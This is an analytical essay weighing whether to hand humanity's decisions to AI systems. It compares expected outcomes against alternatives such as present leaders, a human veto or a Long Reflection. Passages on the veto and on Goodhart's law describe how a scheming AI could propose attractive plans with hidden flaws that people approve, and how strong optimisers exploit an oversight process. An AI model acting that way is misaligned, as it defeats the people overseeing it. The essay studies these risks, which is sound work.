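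This answers someone who objects to values just because they are unfamiliar. But a person might also care how the change comes about. They could accept values that their descendants slowly chose for themselves and still object to equally strange values that an AI chose for those descendants.

Bentham's Bulldog has a further argument for accepting the AIs' conclusions. If your drink is poisoned and you would refuse it if you knew, you already have a reason not to drink it. Likewise, he thinks, if you would pursue some aim after reflection, you have a reason to pursue it now. A reader at Forethought posted an AI-generated critique with a good reply. Learning about the poison doesn't change your aim of staying alive, but moral reflection might change your aims. Someone can want better information without wanting their goals to change.

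Demsetz's warning also applies to people who favour handoff. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that handoff "done correctly" probably leads to the best world if there are moral facts, and to a good compromise if there aren't. He guesses that human control leads to a world that nobody steers by any moral view. This compares a successful handoff with human control as he expects it to go in practice, but a fair comparison has to include the handoffs that go wrong.

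One way they could go wrong is capture. Another commenter at Forethought points out that the companies and states that build AIs can rewrite them completely. These builders could make virtuous AIs, wait until society had given those AIs power, and then take control of them and every institution they ran. Someone who appears to be Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs controlled by these companies or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that he supports handoff only to AIs that are. The commenter answers that an AI's virtue doesn't stop someone from rewriting it later. That seems right, so *g* should be the probability that an actual attempt at handoff goes well and keeps going well.

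### How much rests on the value guesses

If handoff were certain to lead to better decisions and outcomes, even a small advantage would justify it. Bentham's Bulldog needs large differences in value to justify accepting a substantial chance of failure and to argue that the benefits of handoff outweigh people's loss of political power.

His two guesses, described earlier, put a compromise world below a tenth of an optimal one and an unguided world below a tenth of a compromise one. To see how much risk these guesses justify, set the optimal world at 1, the compromise world at 0.1 and the unguided world at 0.01, which are the upper limits he gives. Let

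- *p* be the probability that an attempted handoff succeeds;
- *s* be the value of success, either 1 or 0.1;
- *f* be the value of failure.

The attempt then beats the unguided world in expected value when

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f* > 0.01.

The table gives the chance of success that an attempt has to exceed.

| Value of failure (*f*) | Success means the optimal world (*s* = 1) | Success means the compromise world (*s* = 0.1) |
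|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| −0.1 | 10% | 55% |
| −1 | 50.5% | 92% |

If failure is merely worthless, handoff can be worth attempting even with a 98% chance of failure. If failure is as bad as the optimal world is good, the required chance of success rises to about half for the optimal world and close to an ordinary absolute threshold for a compromise world. Failure could be that bad, since a misaligned AI might create enormous numbers of suffering minds. The two guesses cover how good the better worlds are but not how bad a failed handoff could be, so they aren't enough to determine how much risk people should take.

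The unguided world might also be worse than nothing. Bentham's Bulldog fears that people will neglect digital minds and cause suffering on a cosmic scale. If the unguided world is worth −0.1, even a handoff certain to end in a world worth 0 would be an improvement. But if a failed handoff is worth −1, lowering the unguided world's value from 0.01 to −0.1 only reduces the required chance of reaching the optimal world from 50.5% to 45%.

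His first guess matters most to people who think there are right values to find. If there aren't, success means reaching the compromise world. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that, after reflection, 50% of people might become totalists, 20% might accept critical-level theories, and 30% might hold a person-affecting view, which in its simplest form gives no moral reason to create extra happy people. An AI would then do what a parliament with seats in those proportions would choose. He says it's unclear how good the result would be by each theory's standards, but he expects it to be far better than what people would do by default. One possibility he mentions is an enormous number of digital minds whose lives go well on every theory of well-being.

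The second guess amounts to a claim about who will control resources. Suppose value is proportional to resources, a tenth of resources go to people who use them as the compromise world would, and the rest produce nothing good or bad. The unguided world would then have 10% of the compromise world's value. So Bentham's Bulldog is guessing that these people will control less than a tenth, or that harm elsewhere will offset some of the good. In support, he notes that almost nobody today consults philosophers about what would be best or spends long working out how to do the most good with their career.

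But he also says that most people have little use for distant parts of the universe, which is why he thinks they might agree to let AIs use them. That indifference might also let a few morally motivated people acquire a large share for little in return. Then the unguided world could be much better than he guesses, and handoff would need a higher chance of success to beat it.

### What the six conditions add

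A purely comparative standard doesn't need a checklist, but Bentham's Bulldog still sets the six conditions described earlier: alignment, philosophical aptitude, no lock-in, coherence, intelligence and testing.

Some comparative standards use humans as the benchmark. For aptitude, the philosophers surveyed would judge whether AIs were better than the best humans. For intelligence, the standard rises with the amount of power AIs would be given. AIs only a bit smarter than people could make some important decisions, but should get most decisions only after they show "immense cognitive superiority". On coherence, people change their minds but have far more settled preferences than today's AI models.

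These conditions are absolute in the sense used here, even where they measure AIs against humans. An AI could be slightly worse at philosophy than the best philosophers and still govern better than the politicians who would otherwise be in charge. It would pass the comparative standard but fail the aptitude condition. The lock-in and testing conditions also don't depend on what would happen without handoff.

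However, Bentham's Bulldog says people shouldn't hand off until they are sure they have solved alignment, "or unless the alternative is worse". Taken literally, this exception works like Ord's exception for unavoidable risks. It makes the alignment condition redundant, because the condition then applies only where the comparative standard already rules out handoff.

His other remarks seem to support different standards. Right after the exception, he says that we shouldn't let AIs dictate the fate of the universe unless they are superintelligent and broadly moral, which sounds like an absolute standard. When a reader at Forethought doubted that an AI without a body or any risk of extinction could reason morally, he appears to have replied that the claim was conditional on having guarantees. But in the essay he also expects that an upgraded Claude would be an improvement even if it couldn't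 solve ethics.

An extreme case shows how the possible interpretations differ. Suppose some AIs meet every condition except coherence, and the only alternative is a dictator who will lock in his own values next year. If the position is comparative, people should hand power to the AIs as long as they expect them to do better than the dictator. If the conditions are absolute, people should refuse. They should also refuse if the exception covers only alignment, which would be odd because that rule would permit handing power to AIs that might be scheming but not to AIs with inconsistent preferences.

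The most plausible interpretation is that Bentham's Bulldog holds a comparative standard, and that the conditions describe when handoff would normally meet it. He says his essay is mainly about whether to hand off, not when. If people can safely wait for better AIs, waiting is one of the alternatives, and it will usually be better than handing off to AIs that aren't ready. He is also confident that the uncertainty about whether we have solved alignment will end, saying that in 500 years we will either know or be dead.

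On this interpretation, the conditions are strict only while there is time to meet them. People who believe that disaster is close could accept much weaker ones. That is reasonable if they are right, but anyone who already wants to hand off can easily come to believe this. A government that fears a rival's AI could convince itself that the alternative is worse long before it had good evidence about its own AI.

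### Better judgement and the right to rule

Someone could accept that AIs would make better decisions and still deny that AIs should be allowed to make them. Legal scholars are having a smaller version of this dispute, over whether people have a right to a decision by a human, such as a judge. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) describes the "Better Decision Argument", that people are entitled only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

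Cox objects that this argument assumes we know what "better" is. The designers of a self-driving car might not know whether they want it to hit five people or swerve and kill one, even if it could predict exactly what would happen in each case. Cox also thinks it's a mistake to respond by picking an objective and building it into the machine, because that fails to take the stakes into account. Bentham's Bulldog avoids part of this objection by requiring AIs that keep revising their values, but people would still have to judge whether the revisions were improvements.

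The political philosopher David Estlund raises a problem in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that would remain even if everyone knew what "better" meant. He thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that someone who knows best therefore has authority. As he puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors are allowed to treat patients mainly because the patients consent, and most people have never consented to their government. He adds that if knowledge did confer authority, whoever had the true religion could rule everyone who mistakenly doubted it.

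Estlund thinks a government needs a justification that is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, not one that everyone accepts. Someone who believes that their race has a right to rule other races can't defeat a justification by objecting to it, but a point of view can qualify even if it is false.

Estlund also thinks fairness is not enough. If a coin flip settled elections, everyone would have the same chance of changing the result, which is zero, but that wouldn't justify making people obey the winner. So a procedure must also have some tendency to get things right. His model is a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't free a convicted prisoner just because he disagrees with the verdict, even if he is right. The verdict binds him partly because trials are reasonably good at distinguishing the guilty from the innocent.

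Estlund's test for democracy is partly comparative. In his view, democracy has authority because it does better than random, which is a very low absolute standard, and better than any other procedure that is generally acceptable in the way legitimacy requires. He allows that a procedure excluded from this comparison might be more accurate.

Suppose an AI government would decide correctly 90% of the time, a democracy 60% and a coin flip 50%. If people with qualified points of view reject the AI's claim to expertise, the democracy has authority and the AI government doesn't. They might reject it because, although a chess engine can be shown to be better by its wins, a Catholic and a utilitarian may never agree on what would show that an AI is better at ethics.

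The review *Estlund on Epistocracy* contains an objection to rule by experts that applies even if only outcomes matter. The available options may depend on who is choosing. Suppose a democracy can choose between policies worth 100, 80 and 60, and picks the second best. Experts whom many citizens refuse to obey might be able to carry out only policies worth 70 and 50. Even if they pick the better of the two, the outcome is worse than the democracy's. So even if AIs made better decisions than people, handing power to them might not lead to better outcomes.

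Among other replies to the worry that handoff would disenfranchise humans, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if the best way to govern is to leave people alone, wise AIs would realise this and do so. This addresses how the AIs would use their power, but Estlund would still ask what entitled them to decide how much freedom people get.

Bentham's Bulldog also finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because of its results. Few people object to denying children the vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should help decide which treatments to develop. But people largely agree about who is competent in these cases. They agree much less about who is competent in ethics, and Estlund's objection depends on that disagreement.

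A better reply is that people already hand decisions to elected representatives. Forethought's podcast discusses the possibility of a "President Claude". An elected AI would fit Estlund's account much better than one that took power because it was wise. Its authority would come from the election, and voters could treat its wisdom as a reason to choose it. But an ordinary election gives someone power for only a few years, while a permanent handoff would also bind people who had no chance to vote on it.

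The reply about digital minds challenges the idea that human control is democratic. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital. If these minds deserve political rights, they will eventually outvote humans, and keeping humans in charge would require disenfranchising almost everyone. Human rule would then need a special justification. Estlund's requirement could support this conclusion, because a justification for excluding digital minds would also have to be acceptable to those minds, if their points of view qualify.

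The problem with giving digital minds equal rights is that anyone able to build them could create voters. A commenter at Forethought expects powerful people to create large numbers of minds that vote for their creators' interests. No existing democracy has faced a party that could create ten million adult supporters overnight. Equal rights also wouldn't guarantee that the new majority reflected carefully on ethics, since the votes would go to whichever minds existed.

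Another commenter says that humans might not notice any difference between rule by one enlightened AI and an electorate that was 99% digital. Someone replies in the thread that an individual's influence in any large democracy is already close to zero, so what matters is mostly how well it governs. But this reply again depends on judging democracy by its results, and someone who believes in a right to participate rejects that standard.

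Bentham's Bulldog's last reply is that the stakes outweigh any such right. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, though he warns against taking the number too literally. He concludes that handoff would be expected to benefit at least billions of beings for every human it disenfranchised. Even if each digital mind had only a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting, that would be an expected billion beneficiaries per human. He compares handoff to disenfranchising one person to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent.

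Many people who believe in a right to participate would accept that comparison, because few think the right outweighs everything else. But they would want to know who decides that the stakes are high enough. Voters can choose handoff themselves if they find the argument convincing, but a company or government that acts on it without asking them is relying on its own claim to know best. Estlund's objection then applies to that company or government before it applies to the AIs.

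## Which alternative the process is compared with

If voters agree to hand power to AIs that would do better than the alternative, they still have to agree on what the alternative is. The comparative standard means nothing until someone specifies it, and there are at least five possibilities.

Present leaders and voters are the easiest alternative to assess because they are already in charge and people can see what they do. The best human philosophers are a more demanding comparison on moral questions, though nobody knows how well they would govern. Humans advised by AI would still make the final decisions, so their results would depend on how good the advice was and how willing they were to follow it. A well-organised Long Reflection would give people thousands of years to think, but it would first require a worldwide agreement to delay superintelligence.

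Continued development without handoff is the hardest alternative to assess, because doing so requires forecasting what happens if nobody makes a deliberate choice. It might not leave humans in charge. Bentham's Bulldog describes four ways the far future could go, and humans remain the main decision-makers in only one of them. He thinks that one is probably infeasible in the long run without very strong central coordination, because AIs will be so much more capable than humans. In the other three, AIs hold much of the power. They might lock in something close to today's values, drift towards whatever values spread best, or reflect carefully on ethics. Refusing to hand off to reflective AIs may therefore lead to a handoff to worse ones.

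Here is how a process with *g* = 0.60 fares against each comparator, using invented values of *b*.

| Comparator | *b* | Does the process pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Present leaders and voters | 0.20 | Yes |
| The best human philosophers | 0.40 | Yes |
| Humans advised by AI | 0.55 | Yes, narrowly |
| A well-organised Long Reflection | 0.75 | No |
| Continued development without handoff | 0.10 to 0.65 | Depends on the forecast |

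The verdict changes from row to row, even though the process is the same. The values of *b* also depend on the floor for an acceptable outcome. If the floor rises from avoiding catastrophe to reaching a near-best future, every *b* probably falls, but *b* for present leaders might fall much further than *b* for a Long Reflection, which aims at the best future from the start. The process's *g* would fall too, so a higher floor could reverse some of the verdicts.

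### The exchange under MacAskill's post

MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) argues that effective altruists should put more work into preparing society for human-level AI. In the comments, Dai replied that some of the problems, such as AI welfare and the concentration of power, probably couldn't be solved or reduced to "an acceptable level" without pausing AI development for decades. MacAskill asked why Dai was aiming for an acceptable level instead of thinking about how much difference the work could be expected to make. Dai's framing resembles the absolute standard, and MacAskill's is closer to the comparative one.

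MacAskill also suggested ways to make progress without a slowdown, such as getting the most important decision-makers to listen to what AIs discover about these problems. Another commenter, who was thinking of starting a grantmaking programme in this area, then asked which, if any, of three positions MacAskill held. The commenter had written the positions, so they are guesses about MacAskill's view.

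1. Relying on AIs to solve these problems has a real chance of ending in moral catastrophe, because even aligned AIs could corrupt human values by accident. A sane world would pause for decades. Ours won't, so the best we can do is make AIs better at philosophy and hope that this is enough.
2. Aligned AIs won't corrupt human values. If everyone gets a share of the reachable universe to use more or less as they like, and has help trading with people who hold other moral views, the result will be a near-best future.
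3. AIs might corrupt human values, but this hardly matters because people should leave decisions about the universe's resources entirely to AIs. If AIs are at least as good as the best human philosophers on familiar questions, there is no reason to expect them to do worse than humans on unfamiliar ones.

People who hold these two positions disagree about which alternative to use for comparison, as well as about AI. Those who hold the first think a long pause would be the best option but treat it as unavailable. Those who hold the second expect humans with AI help to do so well that handoff would add little.

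In the third, the commenter first compares AIs with the best philosophers, then says that "the actual humans calling the shots are far below that bar". For example, the commenter says today's Claude has better philosophical reasoning and better starting values than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public.

But courts can block a president's decisions and voters can remove the president, so a political system may do better than its leader's philosophical reasoning would suggest, or worse if it stops a good leader from acting. *b* should therefore describe the whole system, just as *g* should include the people who could rewrite the AIs.

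Dai replied to the claim about Claude by saying that AIs could give very different answers to different people. He wondered what Musk hears about philosophy from Grok, his own company's AI model. This complicates both sides of the comparison, because the realistic alternative to handoff may be Musk advised by Grok, and a realistic handoff may be to an AI that one powerful person prefers.

To prevent power grabs, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that governments hand over power only if leading models from several companies agree on a plan, with investigators checking that the models aren't colluding. This would help here because if one model had learned to please its owner, the others would probably reject its plan. The check is weaker if all the models learned the same mistake from similar training data.

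The commenter also asked Dai what he would do if a pause never came, for instance with a billion dollars to spend on AI labour. Dai said it would depend on what the AIs were good at and how well aligned they were. He had recently come to think that humans are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, so good strategic advice might matter even more than good philosophy. He might ask a strategically competent AI what questions he should be asking it. But he expected that leaders wouldn't think to ask such questions and wouldn't trust the answers by default. So even with excellent advisers, *b* could stay close to its value for present leaders.

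The commenter listed several possible reasons for disagreement, including whether AIs could take over an idealised version of human-led reflection and do at least as well. If AIs could simulate ideal human deliberation perfectly, they could do this, and the Long Reflection would have no advantage over handing off to them. The "No" in the table would then no longer apply. However, people would have to know that the simulation was accurate, and they may have no ideal deliberation to check it against.

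### What three thousand years of progress imply

Any estimate of *b* depends partly on how well humanity has done without AI. In a comment on Dai's post on the Long Self-Correction, Ord describes dramatic moral improvement over thousands of years, through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. He finds this encouraging because it happened in difficult circumstances, when often only a few scattered people were able and free to think about moral questions. He thinks that if we remove the traps where humanity could get stuck and allow enough time, "we should get there".

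This supports a high *b* for a Long Reflection, but gives little support for one for present leaders who must decide within ten years, because they have neither the time nor the protection from traps. Dai also doubts that the protection can be put in place first, since human flaws could send the process off course early on. Ord replies that he expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also wants the process to have no formal structure, so he worries less that a bad initial design would doom it. His reply is more convincing for an orthodoxy that hardens slowly than for a persuasive ideology that AIs could spread in a month.

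Dai calls the same progress mysterious. If nobody knows what caused it, nobody can be confident that it will continue after a change as large as advanced AI. This makes *b* uncertain but not necessarily low. Someone who thinks *b* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2 should use the average, 0.5, and the process with *g* = 0.60 still passes. But not knowing the cause also makes *g* harder to estimate, because people can't deliberately build a source of progress into an AI if they don't understand it.

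One commenter under Dai's post sees no mystery in people's apparent moral improvement, because moral behaviour has become more rewarding and easier. A television star with a million followers has to act well in public or face punishment, and a rich person in 2026 can pay for services that a noble in 1526 might have forced slaves to provide. The commenter thinks the improvement is "99% fake", because most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it.

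On this reading, *b* depends on whether being good continues to require little sacrifice. That is worrying for digital minds, since they could be extremely useful workers and their owners would have a strong incentive to ignore their welfare. However, this reading explains only why the star obeys the audience, not why the audience came to demand kindness, and some of the progress may lie in that change of demand.

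Another commenter credits a network of people with different blind spots who point out each other's errors. This view favours a pluralistic society over any small group, even one of excellent philosophers. The commenter warns that if society hands much of its thinking to AIs, a few prolific systems with similar habits of thought could dominate the network. Advice from AI might then lower *b* by removing the disagreement that used to expose mistakes. Handoff would have the same problem unless the AIs in charge really differed from one another.

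Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a more ordinary reason for optimism: people try things, see them go badly, and learn. He adds that people tend to avoid risks, especially in groups, and that competitive pressures have long existed without causing an existential disaster. Though uncertain, he leans towards thinking that things would turn out fine by default if everyone had a somewhat superintelligent assistant that was really trying to help.

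That would justify a fairly high *b* for AI-advised humans if the floor is avoiding catastrophe. It gives much less support for a high *b* if the floor is a near-best future, because people learn only from mistakes they notice, and a contented society may not notice that its future is mediocre. The absence of past existential disasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, since no one would be alive to observe the record if one had wiped humanity out. Shah himself thinks AI might speed up change so much that people can't adapt, although he notes that this didn't happen in the Industrial Revolution.

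Bentham's Bulldog sees the historical record as a series of moral failures. He quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who challenges readers to name one society other than our own that did not practise oppressive discrimination, start unnecessary wars or treat foreigners brutally, and routinely torture people. Williams doubts that there is one. Bentham's Bulldog adds that it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society not to go massively wrong.

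This reading and Ord's are compatible, because every society so far could have been badly wrong while later ones were usually less wrong. Bentham's Bulldog even says that human decision-making has improved dramatically, but doubts it will improve enough before the future is "set in stone". Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long people have before they must make the important decisions. The failures of past societies are the better guide to *b* if those decisions come within a few decades, but the improvement matters more if people can put them off for thousands of years.

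Relying on the improvement is also a problem because people today might see progress towards their own views even if values had drifted at random for three thousand years. Shah suggests, very tentatively, that people from the past would probably agree that things had got better, given enough time to understand our world. If an ancient Egyptian would come to condemn slavery after learning what we know, the change was probably more than drift. But we can't test this, and a patient enough teacher might also persuade the Egyptian of false claims.

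### AI-advised humans against full handoff

The closest contest in the table is between full handoff and humans advised by AI. Bentham's Bulldog wants a consultation period before handoff, which he compares to the period in chess when a human working with an engine could beat a stronger engine. He thinks that once such a period ends, human control makes decisions worse. Letting a novice veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not improve Carlsen's play.

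One reply is that the chess analogy assumes Carlsen is trying to win. If someone has paid him to lose, an amateur with a veto could at least stop him from giving away his queen. Similarly, a human veto could protect people from a misaligned AI's advice.

How much protection it gives depends on whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose an AI proposes one plan for the future, which leads to an acceptable outcome with probability *g*. Let

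- *d* be the probability that people veto the plan if it is bad;
- *e* be the probability that they veto it if it is good;
- *h* be the probability that they reach an acceptable outcome on their own after a veto.

The chance of an acceptable outcome with the veto is

*b* = *g*(1 − *e*) + [*ge* + (1 − *g*)*d*]*h*.

The first term covers good plans that people accept, and the second covers the cases where they veto a plan and manage well without it. The veto is better than full handoff when

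*d* / *e* > *g*(1 − *h*) / [(1 − *g*)*h*].

If *g* is 0.60 and *h* is 0.20, the table's figure for present leaders and voters, the veto beats full handoff only when people are more than 6 times as likely to veto a bad plan as a good one. If they veto 80% of bad plans and 5% of good ones, *b* is 0.64, compared with 0.60 for full handoff. If they veto 30% of both, *b* is 0.48 and the veto does harm.

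With a more reliable AI, the veto has to be far more discriminating. At *g* = 0.95, people must be more than 76 times as likely to veto a bad plan as a good one. The Carlsen analogy fits this case, since the expert is nearly always right and the amateur can hardly tell a good move from a bad one.

The calculation so far treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose instead that an acceptable outcome is worth 1, a failure after a veto is worth 0, and carrying out a misaligned AI's plan is worth −1. The required ratio at *g* = 0.95 drops from 76 to about 13. At *g* = 0.60 it drops to 1, so any veto that blocks bad plans at a higher rate than good ones is worth having. The case for a veto is therefore strongest when people aren't sure the AI is aligned and misalignment would be much worse than ordinary human failure.

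A scheming AI would also choose plans that people were likely to approve, and it might make a bad plan look better than an honest AI's good plan. Then *d* could be lower than *e*, and the veto would be worse than no veto. So a veto protects best against errors that the people holding it can see. It can stop an AI that openly proposes to kill everyone, but might not stop one that proposes an attractive constitution with a hidden flaw.

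Bentham's Bulldog's other arguments mostly concern *e*. He expects people to resist the moral advice they most need. He also imagines past societies consulting an AI. It would probably have talked them out of some of their worst practices, but many would have survived, and he expects the same to happen with ours.

His point about threats that develop too fast for humans is a strong objection to having people approve every move during an attack, where a delay might be as bad as a wrong decision. The objection is much weaker for questions such as whether to fill distant galaxies with digital minds, which don't become urgent just because AIs think quickly.

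Dai, by contrast, worries that people will accept too much AI advice. In another discussion, he describes philosophy as an exponentially growing tree of arguments, replies, and replies to those replies. Philosophers who have read the same literature already reach very different conclusions. If AIs expand the tree faster than anyone can read it, people will be tempted to let the AIs decide, or will reach wrong conclusions of their own despite the help. Humans could remain formally in charge while approving whatever their AI advisers recommended. This would carry most of the risks of an official handoff without the tests that people might demand first.

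Bentham's Bulldog asks whether we would prefer a very wise superintelligent AI or "a random president in consultation with a virtuous and superintelligent AI". Both options depend on the same AI, which he assumes is virtuous, and that assumption removes the main reason for keeping a human involved. He also pairs the AI with a random president, although the human side could be a legislature, or a panel of philosophers with the power to delay a decision and ask other AIs to criticise it.

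### Choosing the comparator to get the verdict

Even with an honest estimate of *g*, a supporter of handoff can get the answer they want by comparing AIs with a random president, and an opponent can do the same by comparing them with a Long Reflection that nobody has organised. The comparative standard is meant to prevent this by requiring a comparison with the best alternative that is really available. This excludes both a weak president, when a well-advised legislature could do the job, and an ideal that isn't available.

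But availability is usually a matter of degree. Suppose people who refuse handoff try to set up a Long Reflection, with *b* = 0.75 if they succeed. If they fail, development continues, with a 0.30 chance of an acceptable outcome. When they have a 20% chance of setting it up, the attempt is worth

0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.39,

so the process with *g* = 0.60 wins easily. The attempt becomes the better option only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. The comparator should therefore be the attempt, including the ways it could fail.

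The available alternatives also depend on who is choosing. For example, two companies might each give their own AI a 0.60 chance of producing an acceptable future and their rival's AI only 0.40, while both give a joint pause a 0.75 chance. Neither can impose a pause alone, and each expects the other to go ahead, so each compares 0.60 with 0.40 and decides to hand power to its own AI. Each company has applied the comparative standard correctly to the options it had separately, but has missed the option it thought was best. A government or treaty that could bind both companies could choose the pause, and would reject both handoffs.

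The phrase "really available" is useful only if people also name the chooser and estimate the chance that each alternative would work. Doing this before anyone assesses the process would make it harder to change the alternative used for comparison afterwards. But people could still make an alternative unavailable. For example, a company could lobby against a pause for years, then say truthfully that no pause is coming and that its AI is better than a rival's.

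## How much capability each standard demands

Once people have named the alternative, they can ask how capable a process must be to beat it, and how much more capable it must be to reach a fixed threshold. Nobody has measured how *g*, the chance of an acceptable outcome, depends on a process's capability, so the curve used here is invented. Let *c* be how good the process is at working out what to do, and suppose that

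*g* = 1 − exp(−*c*).

On this curve, a process with no capability always fails, and every extra 0.69 of capability halves the chance of failure. Reaching a given *g* requires a capability of −ln(1 − *g*).

| Requirement | Capability needed |
|---|---|
| Beat an alternative with *b* = 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Beat an alternative with *b* = 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Reach a threshold of 0.95 | 3.00 |
| Reach a threshold of 0.99 | 4.61 |

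Meeting an absolute threshold of 0.95 requires more than eight times as much capability as beating the weaker alternative, and about three times as much as beating the stronger one. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 requires as much extra capability as raising it from 0 to 0.80.

A real curve could have a very different shape. Perhaps a process is nearly useless until it can find its own mistakes, at which point *g* jumps from 0.10 to 0.97. The same improvement would then satisfy both standards, so people would not need to agree on which one to use.

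Greater capability also need not raise *g* at all if the process has the wrong aims. Let *a* be the probability that its aims are right, and suppose it always fails when they are wrong. Then

*g* = *a*(1 − exp(−*c*)),

and *g* can never exceed *a*. If *a* is 0.90, no amount of capability reaches the 0.95 threshold, but a capability of 0.41 still beats the weaker alternative and 1.10 beats the stronger one. Someone who holds the absolute standard would have to improve the aims first. Extra capability could even do harm, since a capable process with bad aims might fill the universe with suffering minds where a feeble one would only have wasted it. That leaves *g* the same but lowers the expected value.

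### Whether the process must match the AI that runs it

Christiano thinks a reflection that guides an AI's actions only has to be as wise as the AI. That is a demanding standard if the AI is superintelligent, and HCH, his own model of enlightened judgement, might not meet it. No version of HCH that someone could build can be more capable than the predictor, reinforcement learner or prediction market inside it, and in 2016 Christiano didn't know whether to expect any version to be even as capable as that component. He guessed that the version with a reinforcement learner probably could be, and that the other two probably couldn't.

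He also noticed that making the human in HCH more guarded makes the system less capable, but more likely to reflect what that human wants. A guarded Hugh might ignore every argument he can't check line by line. This would protect him from clever manipulation, but he would also miss every correct argument that is too long to check.

The formula with *a* and *c* illustrates the trade-off if *a* now stands for the probability that the system still reflects Hugh's judgement. The numbers are again invented.

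| Hugh's attitude | *a* | *c* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts almost any argument | 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| Moderately guarded | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.78 |
| Very guarded | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.52 |

All three versions beat an alternative with *b* = 0.30, but the very guarded one loses to an alternative with *b* = 0.60. None reaches 0.95. To reach it, Hugh would have to get better at telling good arguments from bad ones, so that he could accept more good ones without being fooled more often. Christiano left it open whether a prudent human could manage this.

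### When a stronger optimiser searches for mistakes

A process that outperforms human institutions may still not be good enough if something more capable than the process is searching for outputs that exploit its errors. Suppose a process rates proposals for the future, and one proposal in 10,000 is terrible but gets the highest possible rating. Human institutions make the same mistake with one proposal in 1,000. If a legislature considers 100 proposals, its chance of encountering at least one such mistake is about 10% using its own judgement and 1% using the process, so the process looks like a big improvement.

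Suppose an AI searches a million proposals and carries out the one with the highest rating. It will find about 100 traps if it uses the process's ratings and about 1,000 if it uses the institution's. If no good proposal gets such a high rating, the AI will almost certainly choose a trap in either case, and the process's tenfold advantage makes no difference. To keep the chance of finding a trap to 5%, the process could make this mistake only about once in 20 million proposals.

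This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four ways it happens:

- **Regressional.** The measure is only imperfectly correlated with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find that they play worse than their height suggested.
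- **Causal.** Raising the measure doesn't raise the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.
- **Extremal.** Strong optimisation reaches unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent manipulates the measure on purpose.

These problems appear roughly in that order as optimisation gets stronger, so a process can cope with a weak optimiser and still fail badly with a powerful one. Demski and Garrabrant think nobody could trust a human's judgement of proposals highly optimised to look good to that human. A machine that copied human judgement perfectly wouldn't help, because it would copy the errors too.

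One remedy is to search less hard. A quantiliser is an agent that picks at random from the best-looking fraction *f* of a range of options people trust on average, such as plans a careful committee might propose. If the average error across that range is at most *ε*, the agent overestimates the value of its choice by at most *ε*/*f* on average. Suppose *ε* is 0.01 on a scale where the best future is worth 1. If the agent chooses from the top 10%, the average overestimate is at most 0.1. This limit rises to 1 if it chooses from the top 1%, and the guarantee is then worthless because 1 is the entire scale.

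A less capable process may therefore be good enough if the AI acting on it holds back. But an AI built by a rival has no reason to hold back and might attack the process from outside.

Human institutions are also vulnerable to such attacks, so a hostile AI could lower both *g* and *b* and the process might still meet the comparative standard. Handoff is different because it connects the process's judgements to a powerful optimiser that would otherwise not act on anyone's judgements. Evidence that the process gives better advice than a parliament doesn't show that it would be safer at directing that optimiser.

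### Letting the AI do the defending

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, proposes a process in which the people reflecting don't have to be as capable as the attacker. The report is mostly about getting an AI to say what it knows, for example that a thief has tampered with a camera that still shows a diamond in its place. In a harder case, described in an appendix, you watch a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants the universe to contain more paperclips. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to making them, and nothing in those five years looks wrong to you, even if you go back and check.

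The proposed defence doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement works. Before watching it, you would have been indifferent between that advertisement and many others. An AI could predict what you would come to believe after each of them, and in almost every case you would still think that a future full of paperclips was bad. So it would treat the one exception as suspect. This works only if the AI can anticipate roughly what the marketer can. ARC hopes for good outcomes if the AI meets three conditions:

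- it is just as smart as the unaligned AIs it competes with;
- it has a minimum level of competence at reasoning about humans;
- it answers questions about predicted futures honestly.

The people reflecting only have to be "basically reasonable" and able to follow reasoning about as complex as the report's own, but the AI that protects the reflection needs superhuman capability.

The appendix also describes a case where this defence fails. Suppose people slowly go mad if the air they breathe changes even slightly. An AI that looked at many possible atmospheres would find that people went mad in most of them, and might conclude that those in which they stayed sane were the suspicious exceptions. To avoid this, it would also need a way to identify the conditions people need to think well, perhaps by favouring conditions close to those humans are adapted to. It is also unclear whether an AI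 could answer questions about all these alternative pasts. ARC calls this part of the plan plausible but far from certain.

### A long-lived thinker or a large bureaucracy

Even without an attacker, HCH might not be very capable. Its supporters often compare it to one person thinking for a very long time. Suppose someone wants to buy a house and is considering hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods. With enough time, they could study safety, prices and everything else in every neighbourhood. They could also divide the work among enough copies of themselves, giving each copy one feature of one neighbourhood to study. Other copies would combine the findings for each neighbourhood, then compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

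The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks a better comparison is an infinite bureaucracy, which would fail for the same reasons as real ones. The house example works because the problem splits neatly into parts. He argues that good ways of splitting a problem are scarce, and that anyone who could reliably find new ones could make a fortune. People who know nothing about a field also struggle to tell who has done good work in it.

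One critic replied that bureaucracies fail because bosses tell subordinates what to do, whereas in HCH the person at the top weighs every report and makes up their own mind. Wentworth answered that real organisations already work this way. Subordinates have a lot of discretion because no instruction covers every case, and they constantly pass information upwards. Government intelligence agencies exist to inform the people at the top, and in his experience such organisations are no less dysfunctional than others.

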